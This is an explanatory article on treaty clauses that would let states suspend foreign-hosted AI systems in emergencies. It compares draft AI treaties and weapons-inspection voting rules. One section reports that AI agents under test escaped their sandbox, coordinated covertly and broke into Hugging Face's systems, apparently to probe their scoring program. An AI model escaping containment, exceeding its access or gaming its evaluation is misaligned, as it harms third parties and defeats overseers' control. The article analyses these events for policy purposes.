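# Treaty clauses for the emergency suspension of AI systems across borders

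## What an emergency suspension clause is and why it is proposed

An emergency suspension clause is a treaty provision in which a state agrees in advance to let an AI system on its territory be temporarily halted when stated conditions are met. A government that finds a foreign AI system damaging its hospitals or power grid ordinarily needs permission to halt it from the government of the country where the computers are located. The clause is meant to save time by granting that permission before an emergency. Few writers on AI have discussed the subject at length, and much of what is known about how such clauses work comes by analogy from treaties on ships, weapons inspections, health emergencies, sanctions and trade. There is less direct evidence about AI, and most of it dates from 2026.

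### One system, three states

Suppose a company in State A runs an AI agent system in a data centre in State B. The system is a set of programs, built on a large AI model, that plan and carry out long tasks with little human supervision, using tools such as web browsers and code. The agents are breaking into hospital networks in State C, where doctors are losing access to patient records. State A is the developer's state, because its law governs the company. State B is the host state, and State C, which wants the system stopped, is the requesting state.

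C can take some measures at home, such as disconnecting the hospitals or filtering the traffic, but it may not act in B. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it. C's police may not enter the data centre, and an order from C's courts has no force there unless B chooses to give it some. Governments disagree about whether C would break the same rule by disabling the servers remotely from its own territory, and a state that tries this takes a legal risk as well as a political one.

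So C has to ask B to order a halt. B's officials must then find out whether any of them has the power to do so, whether C's evidence is good enough, what A thinks, and what the data centre's other customers could lose. They have little reason to hurry, because the hospitals are not in their country.

But a state can give advance consent, agreeing by treaty to something it would otherwise have the right to refuse. Once B has done so, C's request starts a procedure whose terms both sides already know, rather than a negotiation. How much control B gives up depends on the drafting. B might promise only that it will halt the system on a proper request, or it might let an international body issue the order, or let C address the data centre directly. In most versions somebody in B still has to shut the system down, so advance consent removes the legal delay but not the time needed to carry out the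 shutdown.

The practical delay may be short. In a September 2026 Scientific American article, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, on stopping a system whose location is known: "You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer thinks this would be almost impossible on a global scale. He also doubts that the people in charge of a switch would use it, because they would lose money and competitive position by shutting down a system. In the example, the company in A and the data centre in B would bear those losses while C would benefit, so C would want a written commitment.

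### The parts of a clause

Suspension here means a temporary and reversible halt, as opposed to deleting a model or destroying hardware. A host state can more easily agree to this in advance because a mistaken suspension can be undone. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that an off-switch is only the technical part of stopping a machine, and that the law must also determine who may stop what, which evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. Suspension across borders raises further questions, and a full clause would have six parts.

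1. It names who decides that a suspension should happen: the requesting state, an international body or the host state.
2. It fixes the reach of an order, which might extend to one customer's account, to a group of servers or to every running copy of a model.
3. It defines the trigger, meaning the facts, and the strength of evidence for them, that must exist before anyone may request or order a suspension.
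4. It may set a default-consent timer, a period after which the host state's silence counts as the permission it agreed to in advance.
5. It provides for ending and review, so that a suspension lapses or comes before some independent judge instead of hardening into a ban.
6. It assigns liability for a wrongful suspension, one whose grounds prove unfounded or which went further than the clause allowed.

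These parts depend on one another. B can accept a timer of a few hours if the trigger is strict and the halt expires automatically within days. If C need only allege a danger, B will want a longer timer, a judge, or money. In each case B weighs the sovereignty cost, which is the control over its own territory, companies and security that it gives up by joining.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

A concrete example occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some of their safeguards for the tests, which ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents exploited a flaw in an internal software-package service on 8 July and reached the public internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company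 that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material relevant to their test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production systems. In under 13 hours they went from running code in a single process to having administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had improvised inside the package service, and about 700 joined the attack. These figures, which Perez quotes, come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an inquiry by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators think the agents were mainly trying to understand the program that was scoring them.

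Hugging Face stopped an intrusion into its systems without knowing whose AI was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an attack that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from end to end. By then or soon after, the company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but it could not name the model behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI connected the intrusion to one of its models on 20 July, four days after the disclosure and a week after the intrusion ended. Its staff, following up an internal alert, had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with a third company, and Hugging Face confirmed that two of them were credentials it had already replaced. OpenAI's public statement the next day (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected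 and stopped the activity on its own infrastructure before the two security teams were in touch.

Hugging Face could block access to its own systems, but it could not stop the agents at their source, and they kept running. On 19 July, agents in further test runs gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's own cloud, which set off the alert. OpenAI then stopped the test runs. It reported that all workloads on that family of research models were shut down by 23 July. It stopped training and running the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the testing on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

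This episode is only partly encouraging as a model for the hospital case. The company co-operated, took responsibility as soon as it understood the problem, and controlled its own research environment, yet ten days passed between the alert and the last shutdown. The response that OpenAI describes took place between companies, and no state asked another for consent, so the episode did not test the consent rule. A suspension clause would not have helped at first either, because nobody outside OpenAI knew where to send a request until 20 July. A clause shortens the time between identifying the source and halting it, and in this case the longer wait came before the source was identified.

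### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez tried to find out how common such failures to stop are. He used the May 2026 snapshot of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms and near-harms, which held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He developed his coding rules on 80 of them and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the remaining 1,400. For each incident, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Where they disagreed, Perez applied a procedure he had registered beforehand and decided some of the cases himself. He dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

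In 972 of these incidents, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical cut-off inside the system. In the rest, an institution acted: a company withdrew its product, a platform or cloud provider cut it off, or an agency or court gave an order. Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. He judged that a stop was possible but absent in 632 of the 972, and that in 506 of those the missing element was legal, meaning that somebody had the means to halt the system but nobody had clear authority to make them do so.

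Suspension clauses supply authority, so that last number supports them, but less strongly than it seems to. The pattern reverses for agentic systems, like the one in the hospital example. In the 35 agentic incidents where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was legal in 5 and technical in 30, and most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots. Only 6 involved software agents. The database therefore provides very little evidence about programs in foreign data centres, and the snapshot predates the Hugging Face intrusion.

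The study's definition of a legal gap is also a problem. Perez's rules classified harm from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, on the ground that the main things missing were a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. Claude cited that rule in its stated reasons for 331 of the 506 legal cases, so to that extent the study assumed the cross-border gap. Perez acknowledges this and warns that the result depends heavily on how one classifies such harms.

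The 80 percent figure is more reliable, with some qualifications. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80 percent of the retained incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed and changed 5. The database includes only reported incidents, and a halt that prevents harm seldom makes the news. Withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop, so the 972 cases include both a fatal car crash that was over in seconds and systems that ran for years. It is safe to conclude that halts are uncommon among reported AI harms and that people and institutions usually bring them about. The study cannot show how many of the other systems a foreign government could have halted under a treaty.

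### What exists now

Perez also surveyed forty statutes, international texts, technical standards and company policies for governing AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. They are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the European act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation; the other four act on a service or its use. None of the seven fully specifies how to co-ordinate a halt or when operation may resume. The United States has no statute of this kind, though a bill before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would create a domestic power.

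All seven are the law of a single state or of the European Union. The survey covers three international instruments (the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct and the OECD's AI Principles). As of 4 October 2026, the date of Perez's text, none of them contained a binding stopping requirement, let alone one that a state could invoke against a system abroad. Perez describes his list as probably not exhaustive. It includes only instruments that are mainly about AI, so he would have missed a clause in a bilateral security agreement. His study does not address whether a stop order should reach beyond national borders.

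States have some powers to act, from their own side, on AI that crosses their borders. China's 2023 measures on generative AI direct the internet regulator to have other bodies take technical measures against services provided from outside the mainland. The developer's state has more power. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, and because the company could not sort its users by nationality, it withdrew the models from everyone. Fable 5, the publicly released one, returned worldwide on 1 July. In the hospital example, A could perhaps do something similar to its own company, but C, which has the most at stake, has no such power over anyone.

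C must rely on goodwill if neither the host state's law nor the law of the developer's state helps it. Perez cites as a precedent the response to Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus firms, domain registries and internet service providers worked together to contain it, and a participant later said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

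*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early attempt to write emergency halts into a treaty. Its main provision would have states ban AI systems above a set amount of computing power, initially 10^24 operations. States would also regulate systems above a lower threshold of 10^21. Article IV would require each state to develop emergency plans that show it can quickly detect and halt dangerous AI development, for instance by stopping a training run, or stop a dangerous model from spreading, for instance by withdrawing customers' online access to it. Each state would also have to test its plans regularly. Article VIII would set up a hotline between national leaders for AI-related threats to global security.

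In the case of the three states, Miotti's draft would give B a rehearsed plan and C a telephone number to call. If the agents ran on a model above the threshold, B would be in breach just by allowing their use, and C could say so. But the draft gives C no right to have the system halted, sets no deadline for B to answer, and provides no procedure for resolving a disagreement over the facts, apart from a general article that sends disputes to negotiation and other peaceful means. It ensures that each government is able to halt systems within its own territory but lets that government decide whether to do so. A later draft agreement on superintelligence deals more directly with what a threatened state may do for itself.

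## Letting the threatened state act

The simplest rule for the hospital case would let State C decide. B would agree by treaty that if C finds that a system on B's territory is doing C serious harm, C may order the system halted, or halt it directly, without asking B again.

The main advantage of letting C act is speed. C already knows that its hospitals are failing, whereas B's officials would have to hear it from C and then check it. The Hugging Face intrusion spread across several clusters in less than 13 hours, so if C had to wait two days for B's lawyers, the damage could easily be done before permission came.

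The rule also stops a negligent or complicit host from vetoing a suspension. B may never have regulated the data centre, may value the business it brings, or may be content to see C suffer. Some governments claim a right to use force against armed groups in a foreign state that is "unwilling or unable" to deal with them, but others dispute this right. With a treaty clause, C could rely on B's prior consent instead of a contested doctrine.

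The harms of halting or not halting a system also fall on different states. Let p be the probability that C has identified the right system, H the harm to C that a halt would prevent, and L the loss that the halt would cause in A and B. Counting everybody's interests, the halt is worthwhile if pH > L. B bears part of L and none of H, so if B decides, there will be too few halts. C bears H and none of L, so it gains from a halt whenever p is above zero, and if C decides, there will be too many. Making C pay for mistaken halts would correct some of this. Without such payments, the case for letting C decide depends on the size of L. A pause of a few hours usually causes little loss, so some unnecessary pauses may be acceptable, but it is much harder to justify destroying a data centre unnecessarily.

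### Article XII of the MIRI draft

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a rule that lets a threatened state act. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, the same figure Miotti proposed, and monitor those above 10^22. Article XII sets out the "Protective Actions" a member may take if somebody seems to be building a superintelligence anyway.

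A member may act on "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is conducting, or imminently intends to conduct, activities aimed at superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The draft does not define credible evidence or require the member to show it to anyone before acting. The member also needs little evidence about aims, because Article II treats any unauthorised development that exceeds the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The limit is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much computation as the limit allows.

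The threatened state's action must be necessary and proportionate. It may include cyber sabotage, seizing chip clusters, disabling facilities and military strikes on AI hardware. Members must minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which gives the attacker considerable discretion.

Force should be a last resort, used only after sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". This exception could leave the rule with little effect, since the article's opening paragraph justifies pre-emptive action by the speed of the threat. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, says members must exhaust the alternatives unless there is an emergency. Article XII requires only that other measures come first, so a member could impose visa bans and use force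 a few days later.

When the action begins, or as soon as security permits, the acting state publishes a statement. The statement must explain the action's protective purpose, identify the activities and assets being targeted, set out the conditions for stopping, and commit the state to stop when they are met. The action has no time limit. It ends when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, when the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its chips, or when the acting state decides that the threat has abated.

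The other members promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations, and not to answer them with reprisals or sanctions. They also agree that an action that meets the article's requirements is neither aggression nor a justification for using force. The coalition's Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can apply the remedies in Article XI, which include extra monitoring, giving up AI hardware, a call for sanctions, and a recommendation that members take Protective Actions against the offender.

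### What the members have consented to

The article's authorisation to act and its promise not to retaliate work as advance consent. If B has joined, it must itself prevent superintelligence, and it has accepted that if it fails, another member may act on its territory without a fresh request. It has also given up some of its usual responses. But B has not agreed to help. Article I obliges members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures in states outside the agreement, but not to co-operate with a foreign operation on their own territory.

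The promise not to retaliate is also conditional, which is its main weakness. It covers only measured actions that meet the requirements, and nobody has the authority to decide whether an action qualifies while it is under way. If B thinks the evidence is false, it will conclude that the action was unnecessary and that the promise doesn't cover it. The promise is therefore most reliable when B privately admits the violation, and least reliable in an honest dispute over the facts, where the risk of escalation is greatest.

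International law also limits this consent. The article invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop a suspected weapons programme, the Security Council condemned the strike as a violation of the Charter. A reader commenting on a forum copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 piece for TIME, made the same point about Osirak and knew of no treaty that authorises force against a non-member that has not attacked first. Members of a new agreement could not exempt themselves from this rule, because the Charter prevails over their other treaties. A government may invite foreign troops in, but lawyers disagree about whether it can consent years ahead to an attack that it opposes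 when it happens.

Consent is more useful for milder measures. *Attacking Big Data*, an analysis of possible sabotage against Chinese AI from the Lieber Institute at West Point, concludes that the vast majority of cyber operations fall below the threshold of force. Self-defence does not apply to those operations, but a state that interferes with another's computers still faces other legal limits, such as respect for sovereignty. The host state's consent could answer the sovereignty objection without requiring the threatened state to argue that a training run is comparable to an armed attack.

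Article XII also covers states that have not accepted the treaty. Credible evidence may concern "a Party or a non-Party", and under Article XV a state that withdraws remains exposed to Protective Actions. Because a treaty cannot bind a state that has not accepted it, the article serves as a warning to outsiders and a promise among members not to object when one of them acts on that warning.

Article XII therefore goes well beyond an emergency suspension clause, since it permits permanent destruction by force on the territory of states outside the treaty. Yet it would probably not help C. The draft mainly restricts training, research and chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the use of models already trained would take more invasive measures. Agents that break into hospitals do not meet the draft's definition of superintelligence, so C could act only if it had evidence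 that the data centre was also being used for forbidden development. The article might therefore give C no right to interrupt an attack on its hospitals, even though it could justify a strike on a training run that has hurt nobody.

### Who reviews the action

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in 2025 on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. Its Article XII is almost identical, but the institutions around it differ, which changes how useful the review is.

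The website draft sets up an International Superintelligence Agency, with a conference in which every member has one vote. The Executive Council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states, and it decides most matters by majority. No state has a veto, so with all fifteen members present, eight votes could condemn an American or Chinese strike. The Council would have to report its review of the strike to the conference.

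In the later text, the Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and may expand. Its "proactive" decisions require consensus, and it no longer has to report its reviews to a conference. If a finding of misuse counts as a proactive decision, as it seems to, the Council cannot find either power at fault without that power's agreement, while smaller treaty members would remain accountable to both. The United States and China are also the two states most capable of carrying out a Protective Action.

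Scher and colleagues chose the smaller council to reflect where power over AI lies and to keep the agreement quick to adapt. This is a reasonable argument for letting the council set technical limits, but a much weaker one for letting it judge the use of force, since speed matters less once the strike is over. The later text is also called an agreement instead of a treaty, and its Article XII drops "shall", which drafters commonly use to mark a binding duty. These changes may be only stylistic, but a government relying on a promise not to retaliate would want to know whether the promise is binding.

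### Pretext and escalation

A state that can decide for itself whether an emergency exists could invent one. Article XII forbids using a Protective Action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing broader military aims, and it bans permanent occupation. It doesn't list crippling a commercial rival, but the general rule limiting Protective Actions to preventing superintelligence would prohibit that.

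The history of Cyprus gives some reason to doubt that such limits hold. The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey each to act alone there if they could not act together, but solely to restore the order the treaty had created. Turkey relied on this right when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta, and its troops stayed in the north of the island for decades. The analogy comes from conventional war, but the treaty's provision closely resembles Article XII, since both grant states an advance right to act alone for one purpose.

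MIRI replies that states will act against a threat to their survival whatever a treaty provides, so it is better for the treaty to specify when they may act and how they must stop. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines a supporting argument that if China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, it will sabotage the project first, with cyberattacks or even strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. The paper breaks this argument into separate claims and considers grounds for doubting each. Even if all the claims hold, MIRI's reply is incomplete, because a government that would have hesitated to strike unlawfully may hesitate less if a treaty authorises the strike.

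The danger of escalation is greatest between the two leading members. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) mentions strikes on a rival's data centres as an option and adds that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) treats preventive war over AI as a risk that American policy should reduce. It explores a strategy in which the United States would decide not to threaten its adversaries' existence even if it acquired very advanced AI, giving them less reason to strike first.

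Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that states can prevent wars by being clear about when they will use force. He wants force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", like the force behind a tax law. In his example, North Korea steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. The United States and China tell North Korea plainly that they are terrified and will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. Yudkowsky thinks North Korea would not respond with a nuclear strike, because it knows how that would end. He cites Hitler in 1939 and Saddam Hussein in 1990 as leaders who may have gone to war because they misread how others would respond.

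This is a good answer to miscalculation. It works less well when the two sides disagree about the facts, because a state that believes it is complying does not know what it must do to avoid the strike. Yudkowsky's example is also an easier case than some that Article XII allows. In his example, the two strongest powers act together against a weak outsider, while Article XII lets any member act alone, including one of those powers against the other.

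### Mistaken intelligence and late review

Recent strikes on data centres illustrate the harm that hitting the wrong target can do. In March 2026 attackers hit Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) found that the public record did not establish that those facilities supported military work. The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target beforehand, and to treat it as civilian if the information is insufficient. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) notes that some banking operators in the Emirates reported outages. It also cites an accidental fire at a Strasbourg data centre in 2021 that took more than 3.6 million web pages offline. A Protective Action against a shared data centre could have the same side effects, although none of these events was an attempt to stop a dangerous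 AI.

Verification may be harder for AI than for most military targets. A data center looks much the same from outside whether it is training a banned model or serving an old one. Hugging Face could not identify the model behind the July intrusion even from its own records, so a government acting on that evidence would have had no target or would have had to guess.

The draft relies mostly on Article XI, supported by inspections. Any member may raise a suspicion with another, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows ten days, and Scher and colleagues suggest that even five may be too long. If the clarification does not settle the matter, the Executive Council can investigate and rule. The hope is that members will wait for the ruling before they act.

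Nothing obliges them to wait, though, and the Council has no deadline of its own. Scher and colleagues admit that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it thinks necessary for its security. This is true, but it supports the article less than it seems to, because a treaty can still withhold approval of a strike until somebody else has looked at the evidence, and Article XII gives that approval first. The later review may punish a mistaken attacker, but only after the data centre has been destroyed and people inside may have been killed.

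### A clause limited to reversible measures

Most of these objections are weaker if C may only pause a system. A narrower clause could keep Article XII's requirements of credible evidence, necessity, proportionality and a stated purpose, but apply only between members and exclude force and permanent damage. C would send its order simultaneously to B's government and the data centre's operator. B's law would already require the operator to obey at once, suspending the named workloads while preserving the model, the data and the logs. The order would lapse unless renewed. C would explain the order to B immediately but publish its statement later, to avoid alerting whoever was controlling the agents.

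B would also need to promise not to retaliate until a review had finished, even if it was sure that C was wrong, rather than promising to tolerate only actions it considers measured. B could accept this more readily for a pause than for an air strike, because it would be giving up a few days of protest over a loss it can mostly recover.

In the hospital case, C's investigators trace the intrusions to one account in B's data centre, held by the company in A. C sends the order with its connection records, and the operator freezes that account and leaves other customers' systems running. If C is right, the attack from that site stops within the hour. If C has mistaken one customer for another, an innocent company loses some working time and restarts from its saved state. The clause does not cover copies of the agents in a country that has not joined the treaty.

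It is less clear what should happen if the operator refuses. The clause could let C interrupt the agents remotely, for instance by blocking their connections or disabling their credentials. But C would probably need a way into B's networks, perhaps one prepared in advance, and few governments would welcome that. Remote interference can also go wrong in ways that a local operator would avoid. Even a clean pause can do harm, since the frozen account might be running something that a clinic in B depends on. B is therefore much more likely to accept an order that its own operator carries out than a right for C to interrupt the agents itself.

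If suspension orders are easy to issue, states are also more likely to issue them often. A state could harass a competitor's AI industry with a series of brief, plausible suspensions, each too minor to be worth disputing. The MIRI draft caps inspections at 20 a year in any one member's territory, and a clause could cap suspension orders in the same way. This would limit the abuse, but the threatened state would still judge its own evidence, and the state hosting the system would have to halt it before anyone else had examined that evidence. A country with many data centres would receive far more orders than it sent, so it would have good reason to want a third party to check the evidence first.

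## Letting an international body decide

A third party could check C's evidence before the suspension. Under this rule, B agrees by treaty that a body set up by all the member states may order the suspension of a system on B's territory. C sends its request and evidence to that body, and B has to carry out the decision even if B disagrees.

### The case for a collective decision

In the hospital case, no single government has all the facts. C has its hospitals' connection records, the data centre in B knows which customer was using which servers, and the company in A knows what it told its agents to do. C cannot put these together alone, but a body with the right to demand records from all three could. Such a right might also have helped after the Hugging Face intrusion, when the victim did not know for a week whose agents had broken in. An agency could have sent the traces the attackers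 left to every large AI developer and required each to look for a match. OpenAI had not yet noticed its own part in the intrusion, so its first answer might have been wrong, but it would have had a reason to look sooner.

A collective decision also makes it harder to suspend systems on a pretext. A government that wants to cripple a rival's AI industry can easily convince itself that there is an emergency, but under this rule it must convince states that gain nothing from the halt. B can comply with less embarrassment, because the order comes from an organisation it belongs to, under a procedure it may want to use itself one day.

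Unlike B and C, most other states would neither suffer the attack nor lose money from the halt. This makes them fairer but less interested judges, and many will abstain, especially if A or B is an important trading partner. How a treaty treats abstentions can therefore matter as much as the number of states that support a request.

### Proposals for an AI agency

The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something similar. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on his work with colleagues at MIRI, Scher (2025) described an "IAIA" that would monitor the facilities where countries keep their AI chips. A government that suspected another of building a secret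 data centre could ask for an inspection. *Article III* of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website also sets up an agency. Its notes point out that the IAEA was more than a decade old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it new functions, whereas an AI treaty would have to create a new agency.

The later agreement by Scher and colleagues replaces the agency with a "Coalition Technical Body" that answers to the council of the United States and China. The two powers also run their own verification, and the technical body must give them everything it learns. Scher and colleagues wanted to centralise only the functions that had to be. During 2025, MIRI's proposals therefore moved from a neutral agency towards joint management by the two strongest AI powers.

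An agency that could suspend AI systems would also need a power the IAEA has never had. The IAEA establishes facts and reports them, but it cannot order a government to shut down a reactor. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the special inspection it demanded in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused, and in 1993 announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

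### Three ways of counting the votes

Two weapons treaties and the MIRI draft each set out how a group of states decides whether to send inspectors into another state. The weapons treaties are only analogies for AI, but their voting rules are precise enough to compare.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not, in another member's territory. Under *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the request goes to the 41-member Executive Council and to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who starts preparing at once. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all council members (31) vote against it within 12 hours. They may stop it only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. Neither the requesting state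 nor the inspected state may vote. The inspected state may receive as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive.

CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2022), the treaty text published by the organisation preparing to run it, requires a state that wants an inspection to win the votes of at least 30 of 51 council members within 96 hours of its request. That state and the one it suspects may speak but not vote. The suspected state has up to 72 hours to explain itself, and the inspectors must reach its territory within six days of the request. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force, so no council has yet applied these rules.

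The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires consensus in its Executive Council, both to call an inspection and to change the yearly cap of 20 inspections per member. The host must give access within 24 hours of the council's call, but the draft sets no deadline for the council's decision. It also does not exclude a council member from decisions about its own territory, so the United States could block the inspection of an American data centre and China that of a Chinese one. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule, under which stopping an inspection takes 31 objections rather than one.

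Suppose that 20 states favour an inspection, 12 oppose it and the rest abstain.

| Rule | What settles the matter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (41 members) | 31 votes against stop the inspection | It goes ahead |
| Test-ban treaty (51 members) | 30 votes in favour start the inspection | It does not go ahead |
| Superintelligence agreement (consensus) | One objection stops the inspection | It does not go ahead |

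Under the chemical weapons rule, nine members abstain and the opponents are 19 votes short of blocking the inspection, so it would go ahead even if all nine abstainers joined them. Under the test-ban rule, 19 members abstain and the supporters are ten votes short of approving the inspection. It would fail even if all 12 opponents abstained, because an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

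The example fits the superintelligence agreement only if its council grows to 32 members or more. While the United States and China are the only members, the other 30 governments have no vote, and the inspection happens if both members agree to it but not if either objects.

The version on the website is more ambiguous. It lets a majority of a 15-member council approve inspections, but doesn't specify whether this means a majority of the votes cast or of all the members. Scaled down to 15 seats, the example becomes roughly seven in favour, four against and four abstaining. The request passes if the majority is of votes cast, but fails by one vote if it is of all members. A drafter could remove this ambiguity with a few words. If it remains, arguing over it in an emergency could take up the hours that the procedure is supposed to save.

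A treaty can also change its voting rule partway through a process. Under the test-ban treaty text that the CTBTO publishes, inspectors must send the council a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval. The inspection then continues unless a majority of all council members (26) votes within 72 hours to end it. If 20 members want to continue and 12 do not, the inspection continues, even though the same split would have prevented it from starting.

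This order makes sense for inspections, because governments most fear letting foreign officials into a sensitive site. A pause carried out by a local operator reveals much less, but it does more harm each day that customers go without the service. A suspension clause could therefore reverse the order, making a short pause easy to start but hard to prolong.

A pause might also have to come before any inspection. During the 24 hours that the MIRI draft allows before access, foreign officials may watch the site and check the people and vehicles leaving it. Those checks would catch someone driving away with chips, but not agents that copied themselves elsewhere over the network or an operator who deleted the logs.

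### Powers to switch hardware off

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives its institutions some powers to halt AI work as well as inspect it. If a monitored training run shows worrying capabilities or behaviour, the technical body can pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers it safe to continue. Under Article VII, members must keep chip clusters in declared facilities and accept continuous monitoring there if the clusters have more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

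As part of the monitoring, the technical body may consider mechanisms on the chips that would let the Executive Council disable them remotely if it cannot verify compliance. Under the article, if the technical body concludes that its methods cannot give enough assurance that hardware is not being used for prohibited activities, the hardware "must be powered off", and inspectors or other approved means must keep confirming that it stays off.

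The power-off rule shifts the burden of proof to the host, which must make the use of its chips possible to check if it wants to keep them running. This is workable for a ban on large training runs, which need heavy communication between chips and so leave signs that inspectors can look for. It would be much harsher as a general emergency rule. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is far easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one is not doing something dangerous. An agency that had to switch off every cluster whose agents it could not vouch for might have to shut down a large part of the industry.

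Like Article XII, the rule would probably not help C against agents that run on an existing model. Each member of the Executive Council can also veto the technical body's decisions, so the American government, for example, could cancel a power-off order against an American data centre.

Remote disabling also has a technical weakness. Scher explained in his talk that the mechanism would have to withstand possible tampering by a government that owns the chips, and that current chips are not secure enough. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that would hold up against a capable state tampering in secret. They hope that retrofitting existing chips would take another one to two years if somebody was already tracking them. Until then, an order to power off depends on people at the site, whom an unwilling host can keep out.

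### The record of challenge inspections

OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no state had requested a challenge inspection between the Chemical Weapons Convention's entry into force in 1997 and July 2025. Nor had any state used the Convention's other emergency procedure, an investigation of alleged use.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had plenty of occasions to demand a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) describes the attack on the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018, when a gas cylinder dropped from a government helicopter killed about 43 people and injured more than 500. No member demanded an inspection even after this attack.

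Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, offers some reasons why challenge inspections have gone unused. The inspections are so intrusive that they count as a last resort. The longer they go unused, the more political and media attention the first one will attract, and the more people will expect from it. Inspectors might also fail to find enough evidence for a clear conclusion, which would damage the procedure's credibility.

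Members have also used ad hoc missions in place of the formal procedures. The OPCW lists such missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, and says the drafters designed the formal procedures for a different security and political environment. An ad hoc mission lets a government get an investigation without formally challenging another member, but each mission requires a new negotiation, which advance consent is supposed to avoid.

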